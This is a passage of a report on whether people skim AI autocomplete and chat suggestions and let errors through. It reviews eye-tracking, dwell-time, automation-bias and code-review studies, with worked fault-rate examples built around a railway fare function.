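# Skimming suggested code and text: how autocomplete and AI drafts let errors through

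## How suggested code and text get checked, and why errors might slip through

A suggestion tool proposes code or text while a person works, and the person accepts, changes or ignores the suggestion. Most of these tools now run on large language models, AI systems that predict how a stretch of text or code will continue. Programmers use the tools to write software, and doctors use them to draft replies to patients. Accepting a suggestion changes both jobs in the same way, because the person has to check code or text they did not write.

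Critics argue that people often check suggested code and text superficially. In this report, skimming means looking at something too briefly or partially to judge whether it is correct, and an escaped error is one that remains after a person has had the chance to check for it. The critics say that suggestion tools encourage skimming, which lets through errors the same person could have caught. Whether they are right depends on how suggestions arrive, how people read them, and how often the tools are wrong.

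### The forms a suggestion takes

Inline completion tools predict how the current line or block will continue and show the prediction in the editor as the programmer types. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, predictions from GitHub Copilot, a widely used AI coding assistant, appear as dimmed "ghost text" at the cursor. Tab accepts the text, Escape dismisses it, and another shortcut accepts only the next word. Copilot also predicts edits elsewhere in the file. Pressing Tab once jumps to the proposed edit and pressing it again accepts the edit, so two presses of the same key can move a programmer to a line she was not looking at and change it.

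Chat output comes in larger pieces. The programmer describes what she wants, gets back a block of code, usually with some explanation, and copies or inserts it.

Programmers also receive suggestions during code review, when someone reads a proposed code change and may comment on it, approve it or reject it. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, the author of a change submits it for review as a pull request before merging it into the project. A reviewer can attach a ready-made replacement for specific lines. GitHub's *Incorporating feedback in your pull request* explains that the author can click "Commit suggestion" to apply one replacement, or add several to a batch and apply them together. The reviewer may be Copilot, whose proposed changes the author can apply "with a couple of clicks", according to GitHub. By default Copilot only comments on a pull request, but a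 project can configure it to approve one.

A coding agent carries out a whole programming task over many steps. When a user assigns a task to Copilot's agent, it does the work, opens a pull request and requests that user's review. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users to check the pull request thoroughly before merging it. If a project requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the user who assigned the task, so another reviewer has to look at the pull request.

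Copilot completes prose the same way it completes code. When a programmer pauses while describing a pull request, it suggests the next words, and the programmer can press Tab to accept them.

GitHub relies heavily on the fact that a suggestion changes nothing in the file until a person accepts it. Its *Application card* for inline suggestions states that "No code changes occur without deliberate user action." The card makes users responsible for reviewing and validating what they accept, and warns that code may appear valid but be wrong or fail to do what the developer meant. However, a user can deliberately press the key to accept a suggestion without reading it.

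### A wrong line that looks right

Here is a constructed example. A railway lets children aged 12 and under travel at half price. A programmer types the name of a function, and the tool proposes the rest:

```
def fare(age, price):
    if age < 12:
        return price / 2
    return price
```

The sign should be `<=` ("less than or equal"), because the function as written charges twelve-year-olds full fare. It still runs without errors, the names make sense and the layout is conventional. A programmer who tests it on a child of 8 and an adult of 40 gets the right answer both times, because only age 12 exposes the fault. The same line would be correct if the railway's rule were "under 12", so to find the error a reader has to remember the actual rule and check what happens at exactly 12. Someone writing the condition by hand has to consider that case when choosing between `<` and `<=`, though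 they sometimes get it wrong too.

AI reviewers can be good at catching this kind of error. *The Specification as Quality Gate*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted code review, includes an experiment with five Python functions, each with one planted textbook boundary bug, such as an off-by-one error in splitting results into pages. The AI model Claude found all five in every run. For bugs that only knowledge of the particular field would reveal, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the field's rules were and which model reviewed the code. The fault in the fare function would be easy to find if a comment stated the railway's rule, but without the rule no human or AI reader could know the fault existed.

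Prose can contain the same kind of error. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, asked the language model GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. It returned an orderly list, much of it sound, but with two dangerous errors. The plan advised starting HIV drugs within two weeks of the antifungal treatment, which a randomised trial had found to raise mortality compared with waiting, and it relied on medication to lower the pressure in the skull, when doctors need to drain fluid. The newer GPT-4, asked to assess the plan, rated it comprehensive and in line with guidelines. Both models are long out of date, so this example doesn't show how often current ones err. It does suggest why a reader might miss such errors, since the dangerous items were written in the same confident style as the correct ones.

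### The argument and the evidence it needs

Laid out in steps, the case against suggestion tools runs like this:

1. Suggestions replace writing with checking.
2. Checking is shallower than writing.
3. Errors in fluent machine output look right.
4. Therefore more errors escape.

There is decent evidence that suggestions shift people's time from writing to checking. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In the later survey, 82% reported spending less time writing code when they used an assistant. Reviewing code was the only one of six tasks with an average answer above "about the same", and only slightly, at 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. Among the 88 engineers whose answers could be matched across the two surveys, no single task changed significantly, but the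 balance between creating and verifying did shift towards verifying.

Those are people's impressions of their own working days, but *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, a 2026 study of programmers working with and without a language model, looked at what they did. Typing code by hand made up 99.3% of implementation activity without the model and 48.2% with it. Of the 16 participants who had the AI do the implementation, 11 spent the verification stage going through its code by hand. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier work in which verifying suggestions took up a substantial share of the time in Copilot sessions. People therefore do a good deal of checking, though these findings don't show how well they do it.

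To show that checking is shallower than writing, researchers would have to compare how much of the code a checker looks at or understands with what writing it would have required. Eye tracking can provide part of that comparison. Interviews and observation have produced mixed evidence. The developers in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) often followed a "trust but verify" sequence, and many treated suggestions as drafts to rework, which presumably involved reading them.

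To test the claim that fluent errors look right, researchers would need to put the same fault in a polished piece of code and a clumsy one, then count how many people find it in each. Showing that errors slip through requires a count of the errors that reviewers missed. A record of where people looked is not enough, even if they looked only briefly.

### Why generated code might be hard to review

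In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis gives reasons to expect that programmers will understand a change less well when they review it than when they write it. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code without help has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. Spinellis calls this a control gate, built into the way people program. The gate is missing when a programmer reviews a generated change that has already passed the project's automated tests, so she can accept the change without realizing that she has misunderstood it.

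She has only her own sense of having understood, and Spinellis uses two findings from psychology to argue that this sense is unreliable. The first is the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill tend to overrate themselves at it because judging a performance takes the same skill as giving one. Spinellis concludes that junior programmers are at greater risk. The second is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they know how something works in far more detail than they can explain. Researchers demonstrated this with devices such as sewing machines and can openers, and Spinellis suspects that it also applies to algorithms and program structure. An obvious remedy would be to require an explanation, and a later section describes a trial of this.

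Checks on code were never fully reliable. Long before language models, programmers copied answers from websites and adjusted them until they ran. Reviewers can also approve a colleague's change without understanding it, but the colleague has usually thought it through, whereas it is possible that nobody has thought through a generated change.

Spinellis also argues that machine errors are harder to see than human ones. People make many kinds of mistakes, such as slipping, losing track, misapplying a rule or misreading the specification, and a reviewer who thinks differently has a fair chance of noticing them. A language model produces the most probable continuation, so even its faulty code looks like correct code.

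Many working programmers believe this too. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, gathered blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, used language models to label the claims in 3,100 of them, and built a causal theory from the result. In their theory, "surface plausibility", the clean and idiomatic look of AI code, makes reviewers read less deeply and therefore catch less. Reviewers with too much to read begin to skim, so they also catch less. Reviewers who distrust AI code read it more closely and find more problems, but they take longer. Agarwal and colleagues offer these as propositions for others to test. Their material is opinion, and they acknowledge that language models may have written some of it.

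*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a comparison of human and generated code, fits the idea of surface plausibility. Generated code is often compact and regular, so the paper advises reviewers to look for more than excessive complexity. Experienced reviewers slow down when they see a tangled function, but generated code may lack that warning sign. The finding is about the code and doesn't show whether reviewers miss more faults as a result.

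### Automation bias, complacency and rare errors

Research on the psychology of automation began long before AI coding tools, in settings such as aviation, where people work beside systems that are usually right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews this research and describes two effects. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and it appears when people also have manual tasks competing for their attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Accepting `age < 12` is an error of commission, while failing to notice that the function doesn't handle a passenger whose age is missing would be an error of omission.

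The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. This casts doubt on the most common safeguard, telling users to review carefully, which GitHub does repeatedly. Automation bias can also affect teams, so adding a second approver doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught.

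People don't accept everything a computer suggests. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of electrocardiograms on which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases and presumably overruled it in the rest. That is still a bad error rate, because the diagnosis led some patients to take drugs they did not need.

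Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In visual search experiments, people look for a target among distractors, such as a letter T among many Ls. They miss a larger share of targets when targets appear less often, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

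Planting extra targets helps somewhat. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed in trials with known targets and told participants afterwards whether they had answered correctly. Participants missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the planted target was of the same kind as the rare one. Eye tracking showed that they got better at directing their eyes towards the shapes they had practised on, but did not inspect more items than before. The software counterpart is the attention check, a wrong suggestion planted to see whether the person notices, and it may well share this limit. For example, a programmer who keeps meeting planted `<` signs might learn to look at comparison signs without checking more of the code.

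Searching for letters on a screen is a poor model of reviewing code, where a fault has no fixed shape and finding it takes understanding. The size of the effect will therefore not carry over. But if reviewers also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer, that is a problem for people checking the output of good tools, where faults may be far rarer than one in ten.

### Counting escaped errors

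Suppose that people do check less deeply than they write, and that fluent errors do look right. It still does not follow that more errors escape, because the number also depends on how many errors there were to find. A simple formula keeps the parts separate:

escaped errors = N × p × (1 − d)

N is the number of lines, p is the fault rate (the share of lines that contain a fault), and d is the detection rate (the share of those faults that the checker finds), so 1 − d is the share that the checker misses. The formula leaves out differences between faults, but it is enough to show how the argument works.

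The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Lines (N) | Fault rate (p) | Faults present | Detection rate (d) | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Suggested | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Suggested, at break-even | 2,000 | 0.25% | 5 | 60% | 2 |

In this example, the tool is twice as accurate per line as the programmer, yet twice as many errors escape. To bring that number back down to 2, the fault rate p must satisfy 2,000 × p × 0.4 = 2, which gives 0.25%. The tool must therefore be four times as accurate as the programmer for the same number of errors to escape, because both the volume of code and the share of faults that the checker misses have doubled.

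A detection rate of 80% is generous. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace the figure to formal inspections in the 1970s, which in some cases found up to 80% of errors before testing began. Those inspections had trained moderators, written checklists and face-to-face meetings, none of which a programmer has when she looks over her own work alone.

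The result also depends on whether one counts errors per line or in total. Two escaped errors in 1,000 lines and four in 2,000 are both one per 500 lines. If the extra thousand lines do useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, the tool has delivered twice the software at the same quality, and break-even comes at 0.5%. If they are padding, and the hand-written version did the same job in half the space, the total is the fair measure and the tool has made things worse. Research on real code has not settled which case is more typical. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* describes generated code as often compact, while Agarwal and colleagues cite work that found it more verbose, and report that studies conflict on whether AI-written pull requests are larger or smaller than human ones.

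The fault rate is no easier to estimate. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reviewed existing studies and found that bugs were widespread, with functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing, among those most often reported. That finding does not give a value for p. The survey also identifies model size and training data quality as influences on the number of bugs, so any measured rate applies to a particular model, and new models replace old ones quickly.

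### When reading less is reasonable

If p can fall far enough, a person may be right to read less. This is the main objection to the argument, and it is a good one. Programmers hardly ever inspect the output of a compiler, which translates their code into machine instructions. Nobody calls this automation bias, because compilers are very reliable and the time is better spent elsewhere.

By this formula, raising the detection rate from 60% to 80% on 2,000 lines with a fault rate of 0.5% removes 2 more errors. If the fault rate is 0.05%, it removes only 0.2 of an error, or one more error for every 10,000 lines read. That is not worth the time for a script that someone will run once and throw away, but it might be for software that calculates drug doses. Some of the practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues studied would make it a policy to require human sign-off for important changes and use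 automatic checks for routine ones.

The objection assumes that people know roughly how reliable the tool is on the task in front of them and adjust how carefully they read. They probably don't always do so. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, developers were more likely to accept suggestions when a task seemed either highly familiar or highly unfamiliar. A programmer may need only a glance at code for a familiar task because she knows what the right code looks like. She lacks that knowledge on an unfamiliar task, so her readiness to accept suggestions must be based on something other than a judgement of the code.

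The table treats p and d as independent, but if people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare (the low-prevalence effect), d will fall as the tool improves. Suppose the detection rate drops from 60% to 40% at a fault rate of 0.25%. Then 3 errors escape instead of 2, and the tool no longer breaks even, though that is still fewer than the 4 that escaped at 0.5%. Halving the fault rate reduces the number of escaped errors unless the share that people miss at least doubles, which here would mean detection falling to 20% or lower.

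Speed alone is weak evidence of harm. Dwell time, the time between a suggestion appearing and the person's first action on it, is easy to record, and a very short one suggests that the person didn't read the suggestion. But if the suggestion was correct, the haste did no harm. To show harm, a study has to establish which suggestions were wrong and whether people accepted them.

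## What programmers look at before they accept a suggestion

A short dwell time shows that a programmer acted quickly, but not what she looked at before acting. An eye tracker can show some of this by recording where her gaze rests. Researchers call each pause of the eyes, usually a few tenths of a second, a fixation.

Inline completions are hard to study with eye tracking. Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026) point out in *PosEyeDOM* that these suggestions appear and vanish quickly, move when the programmer scrolls, and may never enter the file. They built a browser extension that logs where and when each suggestion appears and what happens to it, so that researchers can match gaze to it.

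### Half a screen of unread suggestions

In *An Eye for AI*, the same three researchers, Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026), tracked the eyes of 35 professional and student developers as they programmed with AI suggestions. The developers never looked at about half of the suggestions. They looked at the others for about 0.9 seconds each on average, and used fewer than a quarter of those. The researchers are mainly concerned that even a brief look at a suggestion disrupts the programmer's flow, whether or not she wants the code.

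Nine-tenths of a second is hardly long enough to work out what price a function calculates for a twelve-year-old. However, a suggestion that the programmer ignores can't leave a bug in the file, and N in the formula for escaped errors counts only accepted lines. Out of every 100 suggestions, these developers looked at about 50 and used at most 12 or so of those. The ones they looked at and rejected took some time and concentration but added no faulty code to their programs. Many of the quick rejections may also have been sound, since it takes less reading to see that a suggestion isn't what you want than to check that it is correct.

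The average also combines suggestions that developers accepted with ones they rejected. Suppose they accepted 20% of the suggestions they looked at, and spent 2.5 seconds on each of those and half a second on each of the others. The average would be 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 seconds, the same as if they had spent 0.9 seconds on every suggestion. The case against suggestion tools depends on how long people look at the suggestions they accept, especially the wrong ones, and an overall average doesn't show that. Alakmeh and colleagues have published their data and scripts in a *Replication Package* (2026), which may allow others to separate accepted suggestions from rejected ones, but someone would also have to judge the code to determine which suggestions were wrong.

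*How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022) comes closer to comparing checking with writing. It compared programmers using Copilot with programmers working in human pairs, where a "driver" types and a "navigator" follows along and comments. Average looking time was 585 milliseconds with Copilot, 696 for drivers and 664 for navigators, with an average of 2.10, 2.38 and 2.33 fixations respectively. This supports the claim that people look less at suggested code than at code they write, but the difference is modest, at about 16% of the driver's looking time. The comparison with navigators is arguably fairer, because they also follow code that someone else types, and that difference is about 12%. These measurements don't show whether the Copilot users missed more errors.

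### Checking by shape and checking line by line

How much a programmer needs to read depends partly on what she already has in mind. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 people, most of them academics, use an early version of Copilot while talking through what they were doing. They distinguished acceleration mode, in which the programmer knows what she wants to write and uses Copilot to write it faster, from exploration mode, in which she is unsure how to proceed and uses its suggestions to work out what to do. Participants spent a total of 104.7 minutes interacting with Copilot in acceleration mode and 248.6 in exploration mode.

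Participants who were accelerating checked suggestions by what Barke and colleagues call "pattern matching", looking for the function names, variable names or control structures, such as loops, that they expected. One participant described having a mental picture of the code and trusting a suggestion more the closer it came to that picture. The same participant rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. Many of the suggestions that developers in Alakmeh and colleagues' study never looked at probably appeared while they were working in this mode, since someone who already knows the next line can keep typing.

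Programmers can catch some errors at a glance. One accelerating participant accepted a call to a function named `handshake()`, checked whether it existed, found that it didn't, and corrected the name without losing their train of thought. But pattern matching is unreliable for catching errors that barely change how the code looks, such as writing `if age < 12` instead of `if age <= 12`. A programmer who has already decided whether twelve-year-olds pay half price may notice the wrong operator, but if she has only thought "children pay half", either line will look right to her.

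People who were exploring read more carefully. They went through code line by line, consulted documentation and compared alternatives, and one participant likened the work to code review. But they had less knowledge to check the code against. Copilot gave one of them code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The participant spent a long time on an unrelated fix, never found the error, and did not finish the task. Skimming doesn't explain why this error was missed. Another participant, who didn't know a networking library, became more confident because several suggestions called the same method. This repetition shows that the model is consistent, but it could be repeating a mistake.

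Suggestions sometimes prevented errors too. When Copilot wrote a check that two users were distinct, one participant admitted they would probably have forgotten it on a first attempt.

### Reading after pressing Tab

A programmer can also accept a suggestion first and read it afterwards. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers completed a short task with Copilot, then watched a recording of the session and labelled what they had been doing at each point. One label, "deferring thought", meant accepting a suggestion without fully checking it but intending to check it later.

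Programmers can have sensible reasons to accept a suggestion before they have fully checked it. Copilot displayed its suggestions in a single colour, whereas accepted code gets the editor's usual colouring, which makes it easier to read. When the tool suggests a function one line at a time, an early line may also refer to something that only a later line defines, so the programmer has to accept the first line to find out whether it makes sense.

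Participants labelled 61 moments as deferred thought, and 53.2% of the time they checked the suggestion immediately afterwards. When Mozannar and colleagues included the checking done after acceptance, the median time spent checking a deferred suggestion rose from 1.99 to 6.48 seconds, and the mean from 3.25 to 15.21. Participants edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted before checking, and 18% of those they checked first. Much of this later checking evidently led to changes, and a measurement that ended when participants pressed Tab would have missed it.

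In nearly half of the cases, the programmer did something else next. She may have come back to the suggestion later or forgotten about it. The labels also rely on people's own accounts of what they were thinking, and Mozannar and colleagues did not count the errors that remained in the finished code.

Logs from another tool also show that programmers often change or delete code after accepting it. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues, 2025) recorded ten computer science students using Amazon's code-completion tool. Of the lines the tool inserted, 39% remained in the submitted files for the easiest tasks, 58% for the next set and 65% for the hardest. The students had changed or deleted the rest. A count of accepted suggestions therefore overstates how much generated code ends up in the program. These percentages don't measure how many errors the students caught, because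 a student may also have removed a correct line to take a different approach.

### Clover and its planted errors

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built Clover, a completion tool for VS Code that uses Google's Gemini 3 model to suggest one line at a time. Most suggestions are meant to help, but some are attention checks, which Clover deliberately makes inconsistent with what the student is trying to do, so the researchers knew they were wrong. For example, a student who needs `count++`, which adds one to a counter, might see `count--`, which subtracts one.

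The participants were students in the second course of an introductory programming sequence at Temple University. After a warm-up exercise, they had 60 minutes to solve the "rainfall problem" in Java. This is a standard exercise in computing education that typically involves averaging a list of readings. The researchers did not tell them about the planted lines beforehand. Students received credit for taking part, and the amount did not depend on how well they did. The analysis covers 55 students, after the researchers removed one with an extreme average dwell time.

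Clover sorted each response to a suggestion into one of five categories. The averages per student were:

| Response | How Clover counted it | Average per student |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed Tab and left the line alone | Accepted | 17.1 |
| Typed the suggestion out by hand | Accepted | 1.3 |
| Pressed Tab, then edited the line immediately | Rejected | 17.7 |
| Pressed Tab, then deleted the line immediately | Rejected | 0.6 |
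| Ignored it | Rejected | 36.3 |

Students varied widely. The standard deviation for the first row is 31.0, nearly twice the average, so a few students must have accepted very many lines. Ten students never left a line unchanged after accepting it with Tab.

A student failed an attention check by accepting the planted line, a form of over-compliance, which means accepting a wrong suggestion. Failing the check is much closer to missing an error than gaze time is, but the two still differ. A student who pressed Tab on `count--` and immediately corrected it passed, but so would one who immediately edited another part of the line and left the error in. A student who accepted the line, ran the program a few minutes later, saw a wrong answer and fixed it would have failed the check without leaving an error behind.

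Hutchison and colleagues then used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, to calculate how the measures varied together across students. It is 1 if students rank in the same order on both measures, −1 if they rank in opposite orders, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Tab-acceptance rate and failed checks | 0.73 |
| Average dwell time and failed checks | −0.26 |
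| Failed checks and task score | −0.17 |
| Average dwell time and task score | −0.17 |
| Tab-acceptance rate and average dwell time | −0.47 |
| Number of times the student ran the code and task score | 0.26 |

### What the correlation of 0.73 shows

On the face of it, the strongest result confirms the critics' fears, because students who pressed Tab more often failed far more checks. But part of that relationship follows from the way Hutchison and colleagues defined the two rates:

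tab-acceptance rate = lines accepted with Tab and left alone ÷ all lines shown

failed-check rate = planted lines accepted ÷ planted lines shown

The lines in the first formula include the planted ones, so a student who presses Tab on `count--` and moves on raises both rates. Students who accept everything fail every check and students who accept nothing pass every check, regardless of how carefully they read.

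Removing the planted lines from the first formula would not solve the problem. The table below shows two invented classes of three students each. Students in the careless class accept planted lines as readily as ordinary ones, while students in the careful class accept planted lines only a quarter as often.

| Student | Ordinary lines accepted (both classes) | Planted lines accepted, careless class | Planted lines accepted, careful class |
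|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Ben | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Cleo | 8% | 8% | 2% |

Both classes have a correlation of exactly 1, because in each class Ana accepts the most lines and fails the most checks, while Cleo accepts and fails the fewest. But the careful students spot most of the wrong lines, while the careless students show no sign of noticing them. A high correlation can therefore occur whether students check well or not at all.

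Frequent acceptance carried a risk. If the students who accepted the most had accepted only good lines, they would have failed few checks, and the correlation would have been much weaker than 0.73. Comparing how often each student accepted planted lines and ordinary lines would show how well students told good lines from bad. Clover logs the two kinds separately, so its data should allow that comparison.

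The correlation between dwell time and failed checks is weak, though it looks like better evidence that haste causes mistakes because the definition of a failed check doesn't include time. With 55 students, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in twenty. Students who accepted more lines also had shorter dwell times, so the relationship might simply reflect how often they pressed Tab.

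A partial correlation offers a rough way to test this. It estimates how two measures would be related among students who were alike on a third. Applied to the published figures, with tab-acceptance rate as the third measure, it gives:

(−0.26 − 0.73 × (−0.47)) ÷ √((1 − 0.73²) × (1 − 0.47²)) ≈ 0.14

The negative relationship between dwell time and failed checks disappears among students who pressed Tab equally often, and any remaining relationship is too small to distinguish from zero. This comparison may hide a real effect of dwell time, because looking longer could lead a student to accept fewer lines. Still, it suggests that dwell time adds little to acceptance rate as a predictor of failed checks.

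The weak link between failed checks and task score needs a different explanation, which may lie in how the task was scored. The score was the number of tests, out of 26, that a student's program passed. The average across all 55 students was 10.4, or 572 passes in total. The 22 students who passed every test account for all 572, so the other 33 must have passed practically none. Hutchison and colleagues mention that the scores lacked intermediate levels and that some programs did not compile. A score like this shows whether a student had a working program by the end of the hour, but it is too coarse to show whether accepting a bad line left a small fault behind.

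Students could also recover from a bad line by running their code. Those who ran it more often had shorter dwell times (a correlation of −0.47) and tended to fail more checks, but scored slightly higher. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted lines quickly and relied on running the program to check the logic. Barke and colleagues similarly found that running code took up a larger share of checking time in acceleration mode than in exploration mode. Relying on running the code is reasonable when good tests exist, as they did for these students.

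Typing a suggestion out by hand was the only response associated with fewer failed checks. Typing is closer to writing, so it may force a person to attend to each symbol. But Clover recorded only 71 such cases, and careful students may be more inclined to type, so the result deserves a follow-up. Hutchison and colleagues propose giving students feedback on the checks, and a later section covers attention checks as training.

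### Why 12.2 seconds and 0.9 seconds can both be right

Clover's students had an average dwell time of 12.2 seconds, while Alakmeh and colleagues' developers had a gaze time of 0.9 seconds per suggestion. Dwell time includes whatever a student looks at before she acts, while gaze time includes only the time spent looking at the suggestion, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the students read more carefully.

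Suggested lines can appear while a student is rereading the assignment. If she reads for 11 seconds, glances at the line for 0.9 seconds, and starts typing something else, her dwell time is about 12 seconds and her gaze time is 0.9 seconds. If she never glances at the line, her dwell time is still 11 seconds. Clover's average includes ignored suggestions, which made up about half of the total.

The available figures measure several different things:

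| Study | What the researchers timed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Alakmeh and colleagues | Eyes on a suggestion, for suggestions that developers looked at | about 0.9 seconds |
| Mozannar and colleagues | From the suggestion appearing to the programmer accepting or rejecting it | 6.11 seconds |
| Hutchison and colleagues | From the suggestion appearing to the student's first action | 12.2 seconds |
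| Mozannar and colleagues | Checking of deferred suggestions, including after acceptance | 15.21 seconds |

The studies also differed in their participants and tools. Clover's users were beginners, who may need longer to understand a line, while most of Mozannar and colleagues' participants had several years of professional experience. A long dwell time is ambiguous even within one group. Hutchison and colleagues note that an expert may recognise a bad suggestion and reject it at once, whereas a novice may stare at it without evaluating it properly.

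*GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a webcam tool that records which lines a developer views. The paper treats viewing time as an estimate of exposure to the code, not of understanding. A programmer can look straight at `<` without considering whether it should be `<=`.

### Code that appears piece by piece

Chat tools often display code gradually, as the model produces it. Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Structure*, tested whether this changes how people read. They showed 53 people with basic Java experience three short programs, each displayed in a different way. One program was visible in full from the start. Another appeared character by character. The third appeared in an order based on its structure. For a loop, the outline came first, then the starting value, condition, update step and contents. Each person had 34 seconds with each program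 and then answered questions about it.

The analysis of eye movements covered 44 of the participants. When code appeared gradually, they made fewer but longer fixations and read in a more regular order. When the whole program was visible, their eyes made longer jumps and returned to earlier lines more often. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because nobody can jump ahead to code that hasn't appeared yet. Seven participants stopped early when they could see the full program, and none did when it appeared gradually. One said that gradual display "forces you to read every part of the code", and another admitted to noticing fewer details when the whole program was visible.

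Longer fixations did not reliably mean better understanding. Fixations were longer with the structured display than with the character-by-character one, but quiz scores were almost identical. On questions answered from memory, participants averaged 4.36 with the structured display and 4.43 with the character-by-character one. On questions answered with the code in front of them, they averaged 5.00 and 4.93, in the same order. Su and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which eye movements changed but comprehension did not change significantly.

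The structured display might still help readers catch faults like the one in the fare function. In Su and colleagues' example, the condition `num <= limit` appears as a separate step, with little else new to look at. But they planted no faults, so they did not test whether readers would notice a wrong sign more often.

Speed is another obstacle to using the idea in practice. Participants in the experiment saw about three to five tokens (words or symbols) a second, to match ordinary reading speed, while the GPT-5 models that Su and colleagues used for comparison produce about 99 tokens a second. In interviews about the tools they normally use, 60% of participants said they wait for the code to finish appearing before they start to read it.

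## One-click changes in code review and when wrong ones are accepted

Until October 2018, a GitHub reviewer who wanted a line changed had to describe the change in a comment. The pull request's author interpreted the comment and typed the new code, which the reviewer then checked. If the author had misunderstood, the two repeated the process. GitHub's suggestion feature instead lets the reviewer write the replacement code, which the author applies with one click. *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?* (Bouraffa, Pham and Maalej, 2025) examines the feature's use in 46 projects.

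One-click acceptance prevents misunderstandings because it inserts exactly the code the reviewer wrote. But the author no longer types the change, and typing was associated with fewer failed checks among Clover's students. The reviewer also no longer has a second person's version to check. If her fix is wrong, the author has to notice, but has a reason not to look closely, because accepting the reviewer's fixes is usually the quickest way to get a pull request approved.

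Many of these changes are minor. Bouraffa and colleagues classified 1,775 suggestions and found that 26% changed documentation and 17% changed only the code's appearance. A glance is probably enough to check most changes in appearance. Another 8% were fixes, and the largest group, at 49%, were "improvements", such as simplifying a function or making it faster. An improvement may rewrite working code, so it can break something. Pull requests with suggestions also took longer to resolve than those without, even after Bouraffa and colleagues accounted for size and number of comments. This gives no sign that the feature rushes the review as a whole, but resolution time doesn't measure how long authors looked at a suggestion before clicking.

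### Four possible decisions about a fix

*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes that included a proposed fix, which they could accept or reject. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the fix was labeled as produced by a person or an AI, and whether it was correct, so they knew when participants had accepted a wrong fix. The design was between-subjects, meaning that they compared different groups of people instead of showing everyone every version.

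Singh and colleagues expected complex code to strain people's attention and leave them unsure, so they would rely on rules of thumb and accept the suggested fix. They sorted the decisions into three kinds. The table shows an example of each kind, using the railway from the first section, which charges half fare to children aged 12 and under.

| Proposed fix | Participant accepts it | Participant rejects it |
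|---|---|---|
| Correct: change `age < 12` to `age <= 12` | Appropriate compliance | Under-compliance |
| Incorrect: change `age <= 12` to `age < 12` | Over-compliance | Appropriate compliance |

Appropriate compliance therefore covers both good decisions, accepting a correct fix and rejecting an incorrect one. Under-compliance means rejecting a correct fix.

In this example, twelve-year-olds pay full fare if someone accepts a wrong fix that introduces the fault, or rejects a correct fix that would have removed it. A programmer who ignores an autocomplete suggestion adds nothing to her file. In code review, however, the faulty line may already exist, so making people more suspicious of every fix would not necessarily reduce the number of errors that get through.

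### Complex code and wrong fixes

Participants accepted incorrect fixes significantly more often when the code was complex (p < .05). The paper's abstract doesn't give the acceptance rates or the size of the effect. Significance means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, which could be true of a gap of 10 percentage points or 40.

Complexity might have this effect because it makes a change harder to check. In the original fare function, a reader who knows the railway's rule can judge the sign in a few seconds. If the function also handled peak fares, a family railcard and free travel for under-fives, she would have to work out which passengers reach that line and what the earlier lines have already done to the price. At some point it becomes tempting to assume that whoever proposed the fix has worked it out.

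Still, people could accept more wrong fixes because they are worse at telling good fixes from bad ones, or because they are more willing to accept any fix. The numbers below are invented to show the difference.

| | Correct fixes accepted | Incorrect fixes accepted | Bad decisions per 100 fixes of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple code | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| Complex code, people judge less well | 70% | 45% | 75 |
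| Complex code, people accept more readily | 90% | 45% | 55 |

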